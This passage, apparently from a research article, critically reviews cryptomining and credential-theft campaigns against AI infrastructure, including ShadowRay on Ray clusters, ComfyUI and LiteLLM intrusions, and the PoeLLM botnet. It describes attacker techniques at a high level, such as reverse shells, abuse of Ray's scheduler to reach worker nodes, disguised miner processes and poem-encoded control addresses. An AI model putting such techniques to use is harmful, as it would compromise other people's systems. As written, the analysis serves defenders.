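- access tokens for OpenAI, for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for the payment company Stripe and for Slack;
- access to cloud accounts and to the Kubernetes API.

An intruder running code on these clusters could have copied all of this. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights, and many machines kept a record of past commands, which sometimes includes passwords. Oligo mostly described what attackers "could" do with the tokens, but SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* reported them as stolen. Oligo gave no example of a drained Stripe account or a replaced model. It passed the OpenAI tokens it found to OpenAI. Audacy's *Hackers may have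 breached ‘very well-known, large organizations’ through Slack and OpenAI* quotes Slack's spokesperson expressing sympathy for "any customers that were impacted" but does not confirm that any were.

The attackers opened reverse shells to keep their access. In a reverse shell, the hijacked machine connects to the attacker's computer and gives the attacker a command line on the machine. Firewalls tend to restrict outgoing connections less than incoming ones, so reverse shells often get through. If the owner closes the exposed dashboard's port but doesn't check for running programs, the attacker may stay connected.

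In one case that Oligo examined, the attackers tried to gain administrator (root) rights using a program that was not installed on the machine. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in its catalogue of attack campaigns, describes the attackers downloading code "to gain root access", which could be misread as meaning that they succeeded.

Most of the clusters that Oligo identified and reported already had miners or reverse shells on them. The attackers used three kinds of miner. XMRig, the Monero miner also used in the Kubernetes attacks, sometimes ran only in memory, leaving no copy on disk for a virus scanner to find. NBMiner mines on GPUs. The third, a Java program, mined Zephyr, which uses the same CPU-friendly algorithm as Monero.

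Through the Zephyr miner, Oligo found one attacker's account on the mining pool's public leaderboard, ranked 148th out of 3,216 miners, within the top 5%. The rank confirms that somebody was mining on a fair scale, but Oligo did not publish the account's hash rate, without which nobody can estimate how many machines were mining for it. Some of those machines may have had nothing to do with Ray, since an attacker can use the same account for every machine they hijack. Because Zephyr suits CPUs, even an exact hash rate would reveal little about GPUs.

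Oligo stated that most nodes in the compromised clusters had GPUs and that attackers used them for mining. The discovery of NBMiner supports this, since there is little reason to install it on a machine without a GPU. Oligo did not say how many nodes it found NBMiner on or how busy the GPUs were. The only GPU model it named from a compromised machine was the A6000, which NVIDIA sells for workstations. The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* reported only that attackers had mined on "some of the GPUs".

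### How many clusters, and whose

Oligo's firmest count is hundreds of compromised clusters. It named no victims but said they worked in fields including education, cryptocurrency, medicine, biopharma and video analytics. Techzine listed Amazon, OpenAI, Uber, Spotify, Netflix and LinkedIn as companies that may have been affected, but only because they use Ray. Audacy, relaying what Oligo told Forbes, counted at least three very well-known organisations and dozens of smaller ones among the victims. The three largest "may have had" thousands of compromised machines.

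Those three alone could therefore account for the thousands of servers in Oligo's title. But the researchers also said, in a statement that Vumetric reproduced, that most of the clusters contained hundreds to thousands of servers each. If there were only 200 clusters and just over half of them had 200 servers each, the total would exceed 20,000, and the title would be a large understatement. The statement more probably described a few clusters that the researchers had looked at closely, or how large Ray clusters can get.

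Oligo told TechTarget that it had observed around 500 exposed addresses, which could mean hundreds of organisations. That figure roughly limits how many clusters were exposed. If hundreds of clusters with one public address each were compromised, they made up a large share of the exposed clusters.

Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) gives a separate count. Censys, which scans the whole internet and sells access to the results, found 315 hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard on 28 March, 77% of which had an exposed login page. Ray had no login page of its own at the time, so some owners may have added one to protect the dashboard, but the page could also have belonged to another program on the same host. If every login page did protect a dashboard, only about 72 hosts remained open. Some owners had presumably closed their dashboards in the two days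 between Oligo's report and Censys's search, so Censys's count does not refute Oligo's, but it makes it hard to believe that thousands of separate clusters were open. VentureBeat used the phrase "thousands were still exposed" in its headline, although the article cited Censys's figure of 315.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo's account of a later campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) wrote that a few thousand servers had been exposed in 2024. They did not explain how this number fits with the 500 addresses.

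Oligo attributed the attacks to a single group with some experience, which it could not identify, because of their scale and the similarities between clusters. The similarities are evidence that some of the same people were behind many of the intrusions, but the tools were free and the dashboards were open to everyone, so several groups could easily have been involved.

Oligo also called this the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through vulnerabilities in modern AI infrastructure. Microsoft had described the hijacking of Kubeflow clusters nearly four years earlier, so Oligo's claim depends on counting Ray's missing login as a vulnerability and Kubeflow's open dashboards as a configuration mistake. Anyscale would have called Ray's missing login a configuration mistake too.

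### The evidence for seven months

Almost every account of ShadowRay says it lasted seven months. Oligo's evidence for this consists of two dates. The first miner it noticed had been on its cluster since 21 February 2024, 34 days before the report came out. Oligo then checked public records of internet scans and found that "the IP" had been accepting connections on "the target port" since 5 September 2023. It inferred that the breach "might have started" before the flaw became public in November.

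Oligo did not make clear whether this address belonged to the victim or the attackers. The record therefore shows only that the victim's cluster was exposed from September, or that the attackers had a server running that month, which they could have been using against any target. In either case, it does not show that an outsider ran code on a Ray cluster before February.

A start on 5 September is still possible. Bearchell and Bishop Fox had each noticed by the end of August that Ray had no login, and an attacker could have noticed too. Oligo's sample also favors recent intrusions, because a miner that ran only in October would be hard to find in March. These are reasons not to rule out an earlier start, but they don't point to 5 September in particular.

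Oligo's own article states the inference more firmly elsewhere, calling 5 September the date of "the first evidence of an attack" and saying the attackers had "at least 7 months" to use the hardware. From 5 September to 26 March is 203 days, a little under seven months. SecurityWeek then wrote that criminals had been exploiting the flaw since at least September 2023, though the same article quoted Oligo's more careful wording. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* repeats the date as a fact. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), a summary of work at MITRE, does the same and says the attackers submitted jobs "over the span of 7 months".

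MITRE's catalogue lists the campaign as C0045, first seen in September 2023 and last seen in March 2024. Every statement in the entry, including both dates, cites only Oligo's report, so the entry does not independently confirm it. The end date is the month Oligo published the report, which described the attacks as still under way.

The well-supported period is therefore about five weeks, from 21 February to 26 March 2024. As Techzine noted, a miner has to communicate with a particular server, so victims should be able to tell from their network logs when the mining started. No victim has published such logs.

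### Almost a billion dollars

Oligo noted that renting a GPU machine from Amazon on demand could cost up to $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour. Based on a few weeks of observation, it estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars.

Oligo's claim is about what the hardware was worth. Oligo did not say how many machines it counted, what price it assumed for each, or whether it meant the cost of buying them or of renting them for a year, so converting the figure into a number of GPUs requires guessing all three. The $858,480 is the top of Amazon's price range, and Oligo did not say that it had found such a machine in a compromised cluster. Techzine nevertheless reported that attackers had taken over several machines worth that much, though it doubted whether Oligo's figures measured the damage well.

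That doubt is justified, because a machine's value is a poor guide to what its owner loses, especially if the attacker mines only on its CPUs. An owner who has bought the server pays for the extra electricity and loses time to any slowed work, the cleanup, and replacing every password and key. Owners whose clusters grow automatically with demand could face larger bills, but Oligo reported none.

Later writers changed the meaning of the figure. Colter and colleagues wrote that the hijacked machines and computing time cost users almost $1 billion. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, states that attackers stole more than $1 billion worth of data in September 2023, although Oligo had not put a value on the data.

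## ShadowRay 2.0: a self-spreading attack on Ray, September 2024 to November 2025

In early November 2025, about 19 months after its first report, Oligo again found attackers submitting jobs to Ray clusters that required no login. Lumelsky and Elbaz had looked at Ray again after noticing it in some customers' systems, none of which the attackers had hit. They named the new campaign ShadowRay 2.0, and the main group behind it called itself IronErn440. The attackers relied on the same missing login, which Anyscale still did not accept as a flaw, but this time they used hijacked clusters to find new ones.

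Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that these were not the same attackers as in 2024. Their only stated reason was the different techniques, which one group could have changed in that time. They also thought the campaign could have begun in September 2024, but every event they dated precisely happened in November 2025.

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Oligo. Malpedia, a Fraunhofer institute's catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, describes IronErn440 as a group that Oligo tracks. A summary by Wiz adds no measurements, and MITRE's entry on ShadowRay covers only the first campaign.

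### How one hijacked cluster led to the next

A cluster that the attackers already control sends a tiny test job to the dashboards of other Ray clusters around the world. A cluster that requires no login runs the job, which only contacts Interactsh, the free testing service that the attackers of 2024 had used in the same way. The attackers learn the cluster's address from this call and submit a second job, which downloads their programs. The newly compromised cluster then sends out test jobs of its own.

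This arrangement leaves the easily detected work of sending test jobs to the victims' machines. A cloud provider that blocks one sending address stops only the jobs from that address, and the attackers receive responses only from clusters that have already run their code.

The second job had to reach the rest of the cluster, so the attackers used Ray's scheduler, which decides which node runs each piece of work. The scheduler normally picks a node with free capacity, but a program can also specify a particular node, which is useful when every machine needs a copy of the same file. The attackers' job asked Ray for a list of all working nodes and assigned one copy of the download step to each. The attackers did not have to break into the worker nodes, because these take their instructions from the head node. The method therefore also worked on nodes that could not be reached from the internet,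 as The Hacker News (2025) pointed out. Each run would have missed any node that joined the cluster afterwards, but the attackers ran the job several times.

Lumelsky and Elbaz call this a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and describe its growth as exponential. In their list of steps, however, a hijacked cluster only finds the next victim, and the attacker then sends that victim the full program. A server could do this automatically, and they suspected that the campaign was automated, but they do not show that this step was. They also do not say how many clusters had been hijacked by any date, so nobody can tell how fast the attack spread.

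The attackers' script set up a scheduled task on each hijacked node that fetched and ran the newest version from GitLab, a code-sharing site like GitHub, every 15 minutes. When a script failed, the attackers could read the error message in the victim's job history, correct the script and let the hijacked nodes pick up the new version. GitLab records each change to a file, so outsiders could follow these corrections, and Lumelsky and Elbaz compared the files from 2 and 4 November. The script also checked whether the victim was in China and, if so, downloaded its files through intermediaries that work there.

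The attackers could also get back in without GitLab. They opened reverse shells, one of which stayed open for 22 hours, and on at least one machine they added their own SSH key to the administrator's account.

### Code that a language model probably wrote

The evidence that a language model wrote some of the scripts comes from the text around the working code. Lumelsky and Elbaz found docstrings, which describe functions for other programmers, and commands that printed messages for no purpose. Few people document code that they will encode in base64 and run on someone else's machine. One comment, "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well", reads like a user's request that a chatbot copied into the code. The scripts from later in November had a long change log with words in capitals, which the researchers took as a hint that a model had helped adapt the code after errors.

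This is good circumstantial evidence, but people also write docstrings. The attackers took part of their code from public demonstrations of the flaw, whose writers had good reason to explain their code. Nobody has identified the model. At one point the attackers, perhaps with a model's help, removed all the comments from their scripts, and those comments contained most of the evidence.

Lumelsky and Elbaz found that a model probably saved the attackers time in writing and repairing scripts. Their description of the campaign as AI attacking AI overstates this finding, because the open dashboards would have accepted handwritten scripts, as they did in 2024.

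### What an owner could have seen

One of the attackers' programs counted the CPUs and GPUs in a cluster and then asked Ray for 60% of them, which left the owner enough to keep working. Lumelsky and Elbaz, and the news reports that follow them, describe this as limiting CPU usage to about 60%, but the pair also saw CPU usage of 99% on several clusters. Both figures could be correct if the attackers reserved 60% of a cluster's processors and ran those at full speed. An owner could then have found fully loaded nodes by checking them individually, even though average use across the cluster looked moderate.

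To spot the miners in a list of running programs, an owner would have had to know which programs belonged there. One miner was named "dns-filter", which sounds like a service that screens internet look-ups, and another had the name of an old version of Python. Some processes were disguised as kernel workers, background tasks that Linux runs in large numbers on every machine. The miners encrypted their connection to the pool and used the port for secure websites, so their traffic would have looked like web traffic in a network log.

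The evidence about GPUs is limited. Lumelsky and Elbaz found a hijacked cluster of A100s, a chip that no earlier report had identified on a victim's machines. They also saw programs occupying 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use, and concluded that a miner was running in a separate process that Ray did not measure.

The same two readings could also come from a legitimate model server that is idle, because the model stays in GPU memory while the GPU does no work until a question arrives. A miner keeps the GPU busy all the time, so a reading of 0% is evidence against mining unless the reading is false. A second measurement from outside Ray could have settled the matter, but Lumelsky and Elbaz do not report one. The hidden program they name is XMRig, and the configuration they publish connects it to a Monero pool, although mining Monero would waste an A100. They mention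 "significant GPU utilization" on several clusters but give no percentage or duration.

It is also unclear how carefully the attackers chose their hardware. CyberScoop's *Hackers turn open-source AI framework into global cryptojacking operation* reports that they searched specifically for A100s, and Lumelsky and Elbaz write that A100s were a particular target. But the checks that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe are less selective. One program looked for GPUs of any kind before it installed a GPU miner. Others required only four CPUs, a minimum that the attackers later raised to eight. A message in the code labelled a machine a "VERY GOOD BOY" if it had at least eight CPUs and administrator rights.

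### Rival miners on the same machines

Several groups can hijack the same open cluster and then compete for its processors. The scripts that Lumelsky and Elbaz recovered looked for processes with the names of common miners and killed them, sparing only those that connected to the attackers' own pool. The scripts also edited the machine's firewall and hosts file so that miners could no longer reach competing pools. In some cases the attackers changed the firewall to keep other intruders from getting back in.

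Kill lists like this are common in mining malware, as The Hacker News noted, so finding one does not prove that a rival was present. The records from hijacked dashboards are better evidence because, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz, they show attackers killing miners that were running.

Some scripts went further and killed any process that used more than 25% of a CPU. Many training jobs use far more than that, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the competing groups often killed the owners' legitimate work along with each other's miners. This probably undermined the attackers' efforts at concealment, since an owner may overlook some busy nodes but will probably investigate when a training job keeps failing.

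One explanation is that different groups wrote different scripts. The reverse shells connected to servers in seven countries, which could have belonged to several attackers or to one attacker with backups. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* treats IronErn440 as one of several groups in the campaign. Some of the activity Oligo observed may therefore have been unrelated to IronErn440.

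### Takedowns and the second wave

Oligo reported the attackers' GitLab account, and GitLab removed the account and its code on 5 November. On 10 November the attackers opened a new repository on GitHub. Lumelsky and Elbaz found its address in a job on a hijacked cluster, and Oligo reported the GitHub account. GitHub blocked it on 17 November, but the attackers opened another within two hours. The campaign was still running when Oligo published its report the next day.

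A GitHub spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had removed accounts that broke its rules against content supporting malware campaigns. This is independent evidence that the accounts existed and broke those rules, but it doesn't show how many clusters downloaded anything from them.

Lumelsky and Elbaz thought the speed of the attackers' return pointed to automation. But a person could easily open a free account and upload some files in two hours, and the attackers had taken five days to return after the GitLab takedown.

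Removing an account cuts the hijacked nodes off from new versions of the script, but it does not stop miners that are already running or close reverse shells. The attackers could direct the nodes to a new address through those shells or by submitting another job to a dashboard that was still open.

In the second wave the attackers paid more attention to GPUs. Their new program used NVIDIA's status tool to check whether a machine had one. They also began to use Rigel, a miner made for GPUs, and one of the new scripts contained the address of a mining pool for the cryptocurrency Zano. Like the GPU miner in the 2021 Kubeflow attack, this is good evidence that the attackers wanted GPUs, and better evidence than the 0% reading, but it doesn't show how many GPUs mined or for how long.

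The attackers rose to first place in a new mining pool with a little over 100 registered miners, and their hash rate kept growing until Oligo reported them to GitHub. First place in such a small pool is weak evidence of a large operation, because the pool may have had no other large miners. The pool in which Oligo had traced an attacker in 2024 had more than 3,000 miners. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't give the hash rate or name the coin.

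The largest victim they describe is a cluster of more than a thousand nodes, with 60% of it at full CPU load. They put its price at over $3 million a year in one place and at $4 million in another, apparently based on hourly rental rates. They refer to clusters with thousands of nodes in a heading, but give details of only this one.

Even $4 million a year is less than 46 cents an hour per node. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of a single A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the nodes probably did not have one. The full CPU load also suggests CPU mining. Like Oligo's billion-dollar figure from 2024, the price reflects the value of the hardware, not the owner's loss.

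### Data theft and denial of service

Some clusters gave the attackers access to data that may have been worth more than the computing time. One server was connected to a shared disk that held a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. That is a lot of private work, but Lumelsky and Elbaz's claim that the archive would expand to petabytes is not credible, because compression would have had to shrink source code and model weights more than four thousandfold.

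The pair do not report that anyone copied the archive, only that attackers "could" steal models and code from the machines they controlled. They do report that the attackers took the credentials for one database from Ray's job settings and configuration files. These credentials gave full control over data that a live application used. Wiz's summary does not make this distinction between possible and reported theft, and lists source code, models and datasets among the things the attackers exfiltrated.

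The attackers also used hijacked machines for denial-of-service attacks, as the Panamorfi attackers had done with Jupyter notebooks. Their tool, sockstress, opens connections to a server and leaves them open until the server has no capacity for new ones. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the targets as production websites, but the command they publish is directed at a port that mining pools commonly use. They also suggest that the target may have been a competing pool, which seems the better explanation because the attackers also killed rival miners on the clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the group may have rented out its capacity for such attacks, but they identify no customer.

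### How many Ray servers were exposed

The most widely repeated figure from the campaign is the number of Ray servers open to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz put it at over 200,000 in one passage and over 230,000 in another, and The Hacker News reported more than 230,500. Lumelsky and Elbaz refer to their own scans but credit their charts to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots but don't estimate how many.

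Their growth figures are also inconsistent. They write that they had observed a few thousand exposed servers in 2024 and that the number had since grown tenfold, but tenfold growth to 200,000 would require about 20,000 servers at the start.

Other counts are far lower. Censys found 315 hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard in March 2024, so 230,000 would be more than 700 times as many about 20 months later. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for 15 tools for running language models, made with FOFA, another search engine of this kind. On 20 April 2025, the search found 365 services running Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests to a model. Ray's dashboards appear on a different port, so this count does not cover them, and the search would have missed any service whose owner had changed the page title or the port.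 The same study found 155,423 exposed copies of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. If Oligo's number is right, exposed Ray servers in November outnumbered the Ollama servers found in April, although Ray is a specialist's tool for running many machines together.

Censys (2026) counted about 183,000 addresses that exposed at least one of 43 AI tools in October 2025, the month before Oligo's report. If Ray was among the 43, Oligo's figure for Ray alone is larger than Censys's total for all of them. Censys's total rose by about 60% over the next nine months, to more than 294,000, which is rapid growth but far less than 700-fold.

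None of these counts measures quite what Oligo measured, and none rules out a large number of new Ray servers. Honeypots could explain much of the gap. After the publicity of 2024, security researchers had good reason to set up honeypots that imitate an open Ray dashboard. Some honeypots imitate many programs on many ports, and a search engine that counts services could list one such machine repeatedly. Until somebody publishes a count that excludes honeypots, 200,000 is best treated as the number of search results that looked like Ray.

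CyberScoop reported that Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the exposed servers as vulnerable or compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that many of the exposed servers belonged to start-ups, research labs and cloud AI environments. SecurityWeek instead reported that many servers belonging to such organisations "have been compromised in this campaign".

A scan of the internet also misses some machines at risk, because attackers can reach copies of Ray that are not exposed to the internet. In November 2025 Ray's developers fixed a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that let a malicious web page attack Ray on the visitor's own computer. The page's domain name first leads to the attacker's server and then switches to the visitor's machine, so the browser treats Ray as part of the same website and passes the attacker's requests to it. Ray tried to reject requests from browsers, but pages opened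 in Firefox and Safari could get around the check. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48198 · Anyscale · Ray*, an entry in a Russian security company's database, gives a figure of about 2,100 vulnerable instances, with no source or method for the count.

In August 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting this flaw and gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). Attackers also kept using the older route. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes miners that entered through an exposed Ray job agent, a year after the GitHub takedowns.

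## Attacks on model servers and falsified GPU readings in 2026

Up to 2025, attackers mostly got in through software for training models and running jobs. In 2026 they also turned to model servers, programs that load a finished model into memory and answer requests with text or pictures. Attackers have many more model servers to choose from, as the search by Hou and colleagues had shown for Ollama.

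Large models need a GPU to answer at a usable speed, but small ones run on an ordinary processor. Much of the other software that companies call AI infrastructure only forwards requests or looks up documents. The hijacking of an "AI server" is therefore weak evidence that the attackers got a GPU.

### A mining botnet on image generators

ComfyUI is a program for making images with models such as Stable Diffusion. The user links boxes on a screen, each of which performs one step, such as loading a model or saving a picture. Some add-ons from other developers include boxes that accept Python code, which the server then runs. That may be reasonable on a private computer, but if the server is open to the internet without a password, a stranger can use such a box to run code, as they could with an open Jupyter notebook.

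Someone used exposed ComfyUI servers to build a botnet, a set of hijacked machines under one operator's control. On 12 March 2026, Censys noticed an open folder on the operator's server. The folder grew from a handful of files to more than a hundred over the following days. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes the tools and records in it.

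The operator's scanner checked addresses in the Amazon, Google and Oracle clouds. If a ComfyUI server already had an add-on that ran code, the scanner used it. If not, the scanner looked for ComfyUI-Manager, a tool for installing add-ons, and used it to install a package that ran the operator's code during installation. Most successful break-ins used ComfyUI-Manager, so owners were at risk even if they had never installed an unsafe add-on.

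The folder also held the results of one scanning cycle, which covered about 6,400 addresses.

| What the scanner recorded | Number |
|---|---|
| Servers that answered as ComfyUI | 624 |
| Servers with ComfyUI-Manager | 359 |
| Servers marked as vulnerable | 214 |
| Servers that already had an add-on that runs code | 80 |
| Successful break-ins | 97 |

An attacker's own figures are rarely available, but these probably include mistakes. Censys checked the servers marked as vulnerable and found that many were open but some required a login. Either the scanner had been wrong about those or their owners had since secured them. The scanner had also encountered many honeypots.

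Censys found just over 1,000 exposed ComfyUI servers after filtering out honeypots. The operator's full list had 105,210 addresses, which would have yielded about 10,000 ComfyUI servers at the rate seen in this one cycle. So either the cycle covered a part of the list with unusually many ComfyUI servers, or many of the 624 servers were honeypots. In both cases it would be a mistake to scale up the 97 break-ins to the whole list.

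ComfyUI servers are more likely to have GPUs than most of the other machines that attackers hijacked in 2026, because image generation is very slow without them. The malware installed XMRig to mine Monero on the CPUs and lolMiner to mine Conflux on the GPUs. The operator's dashboard had a database with a row for each hijacked machine and columns for its CPU hash rate, its GPU hash rate and a full list of its GPUs. Censys published only the database's layout, not the data that would show how many GPUs were mining and how fast.

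Both miners used the Kryptex pool. Censys looked up the operator's account there and found that it had earned nothing on 11 March but was making money by 28 March. This shows that the mining worked, but the income alone doesn't show how much of it came from GPUs.

The operator may also have had access to better hardware. According to the command history, the operator created an SSH key named "a100" and then logged in as administrator to a machine on China Mobile's network. ComfyUI had appeared on that machine from time to time, and Censys could not tell whether the operator owned it or had hijacked it. The key's name suggests that the operator believed the machine had an A100, but it is weak evidence that the machine actually had one.

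By early April the operator had a new version of the malware, which switched each NVIDIA GPU into a mode that allows only one program to use it. This kept rival miners out, but it would also have locked out ComfyUI once the miner had the GPU. An owner who tried to generate an image would then probably have noticed a problem, however well the miner was hidden.

The malware also searched for more than 100 names associated with rival miners and killed the miners it found. It killed those of a competing botnet called Hisana and also rewrote their settings so that any mining they still did would pay the new operator. An investigator who identified the software on such a machine could easily attribute the mining to the wrong group.

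Restarting the server did not stop the attack. The operator had added a fake add-on called "GPU Performance Monitor", which displayed the GPU's name but also downloaded the malware again every six hours. The operator had also stored a second copy of the attack in the workflow that ComfyUI loads when it starts. Some servers may have been used as relays as well as miners, because the folder contained a program that turned a machine into a private network server and registered it with the dashboard. Censys thought the operator might have planned to sell access to these servers.

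### Attackers who wanted keys more than chips

In early July 2026, researchers at XLab, part of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, noticed another botnet that sought out ComfyUI and Ollama. XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026) takes the botnet's name from the operators' code, which labels the control program "n4d mesh controller".

The NadMesh botnet gets lists of AI services from Shodan and moves them towards the front of its scanning queue. XLab says these services have the highest priority, although in its own table they rank below repeat scans of machines already found to be open. NadMesh has more than 20 ways of getting in, including through open Kubernetes APIs. It also attacks servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models operate other programs. If an MCP server has a tool for running commands and requires no login, a stranger can use that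 tool to run commands. The hijacked machines also probe port 8265, which Ray's dashboard uses, but XLab's table of attack methods has no entry for Ray.

Once NadMesh is on a machine, it collects Amazon account keys, Kubernetes tokens, passwords stored in settings, and the names of any AI models it finds. The operators' control panel counts the distinct Amazon keys. QiAnXin XLab concluded that the operators cared more about these than about the machine itself. The sample record in XLab's article supports this, because it has fields for the operating system and processor type but none for GPUs, which somebody planning to mine on them would need. XLab does not describe a miner either.

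NadMesh is therefore not evidence that attackers used the accelerators on victims' own machines. A thief could still use a stolen Amazon key to rent GPUs at the victim's expense, and the same is true of the credentials that the Qubitstrike attackers took from notebooks. XLab said the botnet was at an early stage.

NadMesh also makes honeypots less useful for measuring it. If the botnet has installed itself at one address ten times without recording a failure, it labels the address a honeypot and stops attacking it.

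Microsoft's investigators saw attackers take a similar interest in keys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three break-ins, each at a different kind of AI service.

The first service was LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests from a company's applications to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider of AI models. The models usually run on the provider's machines, so the gateway needs no GPU, but it holds the keys that give the company paid access to the models.

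The intruder probably combined two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands on the gateway, and the other, in a web framework called Starlette, could let a visitor get past the login. The intruder copied keys and passwords from the gateway's settings, then used one of the passwords to open its database and take more keys. There were also signs of CPU mining. The intruder prepared the machine to mine with XMRig or a very similar program, and changed a processor setting that speeds up RandomX, the algorithm behind Monero.

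Another intruder got in through Kestra, which runs automated workflows, by a route much like the one into Kubeflow in 2021. They probably bypassed the login through a known flaw, then defined a workflow that ran their own commands. The commands read passwords from the settings of neighbouring containers and started XMRig, again with the processor tuned for Monero.

The intruder altered RAGFlow, a program that lets a model answer questions from a company's documents, to send the intruder a copy of any new key entered for a model provider. There was no miner on RAGFlow. Gund and Maniath nevertheless write that attackers made money from computing resources "across the cases". They do not mention a GPU in their account of the three break-ins.

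Microsoft also noticed that several of the intruders' programs had orderly code and explanatory comments, much like the scripts in ShadowRay 2.0. Lumelsky and Elbaz had concluded that a language model probably wrote those scripts, but Microsoft declined to draw a conclusion about who or what had written the intruders' programs.

The security company Darktrace found what looks like mining on another LiteLLM gateway. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a rented cloud machine downloaded 3.42 megabytes from a server that appeared to host XMRig, and minutes later began connecting repeatedly to a mining pool. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, which reproduces Darktrace's text, identifies the machine as a LiteLLM proxy. Darktrace could see only network traffic, not the machine's logs, and could not confirm how the miner had started, but a working miner would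 produce repeated connections to a pool.

In *33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments and the C2 Servers*, the threat-hunting company Hunt.io counted 33,688 LiteLLM gateways that were reachable from the internet. Many of them may have been reachable on purpose and protected by a key, because gateways are built to accept requests over a network.

### PoeLLM and its 3,400 servers

In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the security research group of the American telecoms company Lumen, disclosed a much larger mining campaign whose main targets also included vulnerable LiteLLM gateways. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reports that the campaign had been running since April and that most of the infected servers were in the United States and Western Europe.

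The researchers named the malware PoeLLM because it uses a poem to find the attackers' server. The attackers posted the poem on GitHub, and the malware picks out four words from fixed places in it. A dictionary inside the malware turns each word into a number, and the four numbers form the server's internet address. To move to a new server, the attackers only have to edit the poem, which they did about a dozen times. In *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026), Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs says that a researcher who found the poem without having seen the malware would have no reason to be suspicious.

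The first version of the poem dates from 13 April. After a short test, the attackers began searching the internet in May for LiteLLM and Gotenberg, a program that converts documents to PDF. Black Lotus Labs came across the attackers in early June while investigating a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices. A hijacked Sentry machine had contacted an unfamiliar server and then started scanning for other victims. Like the Ray clusters in ShadowRay 2.0, the hijacked servers did much of the searching, and some also carried out attacks.

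The software on the victims' machines suggests that few had GPUs. Most appeared to be running AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama, and hundreds ran Gotenberg or Gitea, which stores source code. Gotenberg and Gitea don't use GPUs, and a LiteLLM gateway needs one only if it shares a machine with a model. Ollama will use a GPU if one is available, but people also run it on laptops and cheap rented servers. The 3,400 servers were also hijacked over about six months, so the number mining at any one time may have been much lower.

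The evidence of mining is better than for most campaigns. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, PoeLLM installed XMRig and another miner called Iron. The main thing the first 900 victims had in common was contact with a Russian mining service. The miners connected to Kryptex, which the ComfyUI operator also used. Kryptex is a popular pool, so this is weak evidence of a link, and Black Lotus Labs had seen no links between PoeLLM and other campaigns.

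English described the botnet as "a private army of AI-enabled proxies", which goes beyond what his team had observed. He told Kapko that anything the attackers had achieved apart from mining and scanning was still under investigation. The malware could let them use the AI models on hijacked servers, but the researchers had not reported anyone doing so.

Other evidence also suggests that intruders on Ollama servers use CPUs for mining. Akamai, which sells web security and content delivery, set up a honeypot that imitated an Ollama server and caught an intruder who installed the miner XMRig. The intruder limited the miner to 50% of the CPU to avoid attention and routed its traffic through a network of other machines so that the owner could not stop it by blocking one address. On a real Ollama server with a GPU, this attack would have used part of the CPU and left the GPU free.

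In November another group, or the same one, found a way to attack Ollama through its models. Ollama normally downloads models from an online library. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) describes malware that poses as such a library and offers a fake model, which plants a miner on the server that downloads it. Like PoeLLM, the malware finds its control server by reading poems. The similarity suggests a connection, but PoeLLM's method had been public since October and anyone could have copied it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent, examined the malware and wrote the article.

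### The Ray flaw that works through a web browser

All of these attacks required a server that the attacker could reach directly. CVE-2025-62593, which Ray's developers fixed in November 2025, also exposed copies of Ray that listened only on the loopback interface and so accepted connections only from the same computer. If someone browsed the web on the computer running Ray, a malicious page could send commands to Ray through their browser.

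The older flaw, CVE-2023-48022, is Ray's lack of a login. An attacker can exploit it on any Ray cluster that is open to connections, without any action by the owner. The browser flaw doesn't require an open cluster, but somebody has to visit the attacker's page in Firefox or Safari while Ray is running. An internet scan can count the clusters exposed to the older flaw, but it would miss a developer's laptop behind a home router.

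Anyscale had maintained that owners were responsible for keeping strangers away from Ray, but the browser flaw could let strangers in even when owners had done so. Ray's developers treated this one as a flaw from the start.

CISA warned in August 2026, about nine months after the fix, that attackers were using the flaw. The warning confirms that there were real attacks, but it does not show how many or whether any involved mining. People rarely browse the web on a server with eight H100s, so attacks made this way probably reached developers' computers instead. An attacker might have gained more from a developer's passwords for a larger cluster than from the computer's own chips.

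Ray added its optional login that November, the same month as the fix. Updating Ray was enough to protect against malicious web pages, but an exposed dashboard stayed open to everyone unless its owner also turned on the login.

By version 2.61, the login was on by default everywhere. A token should also help against malicious web pages, since the page would have to know the token.

### SANSAR and the falsified GPU readings

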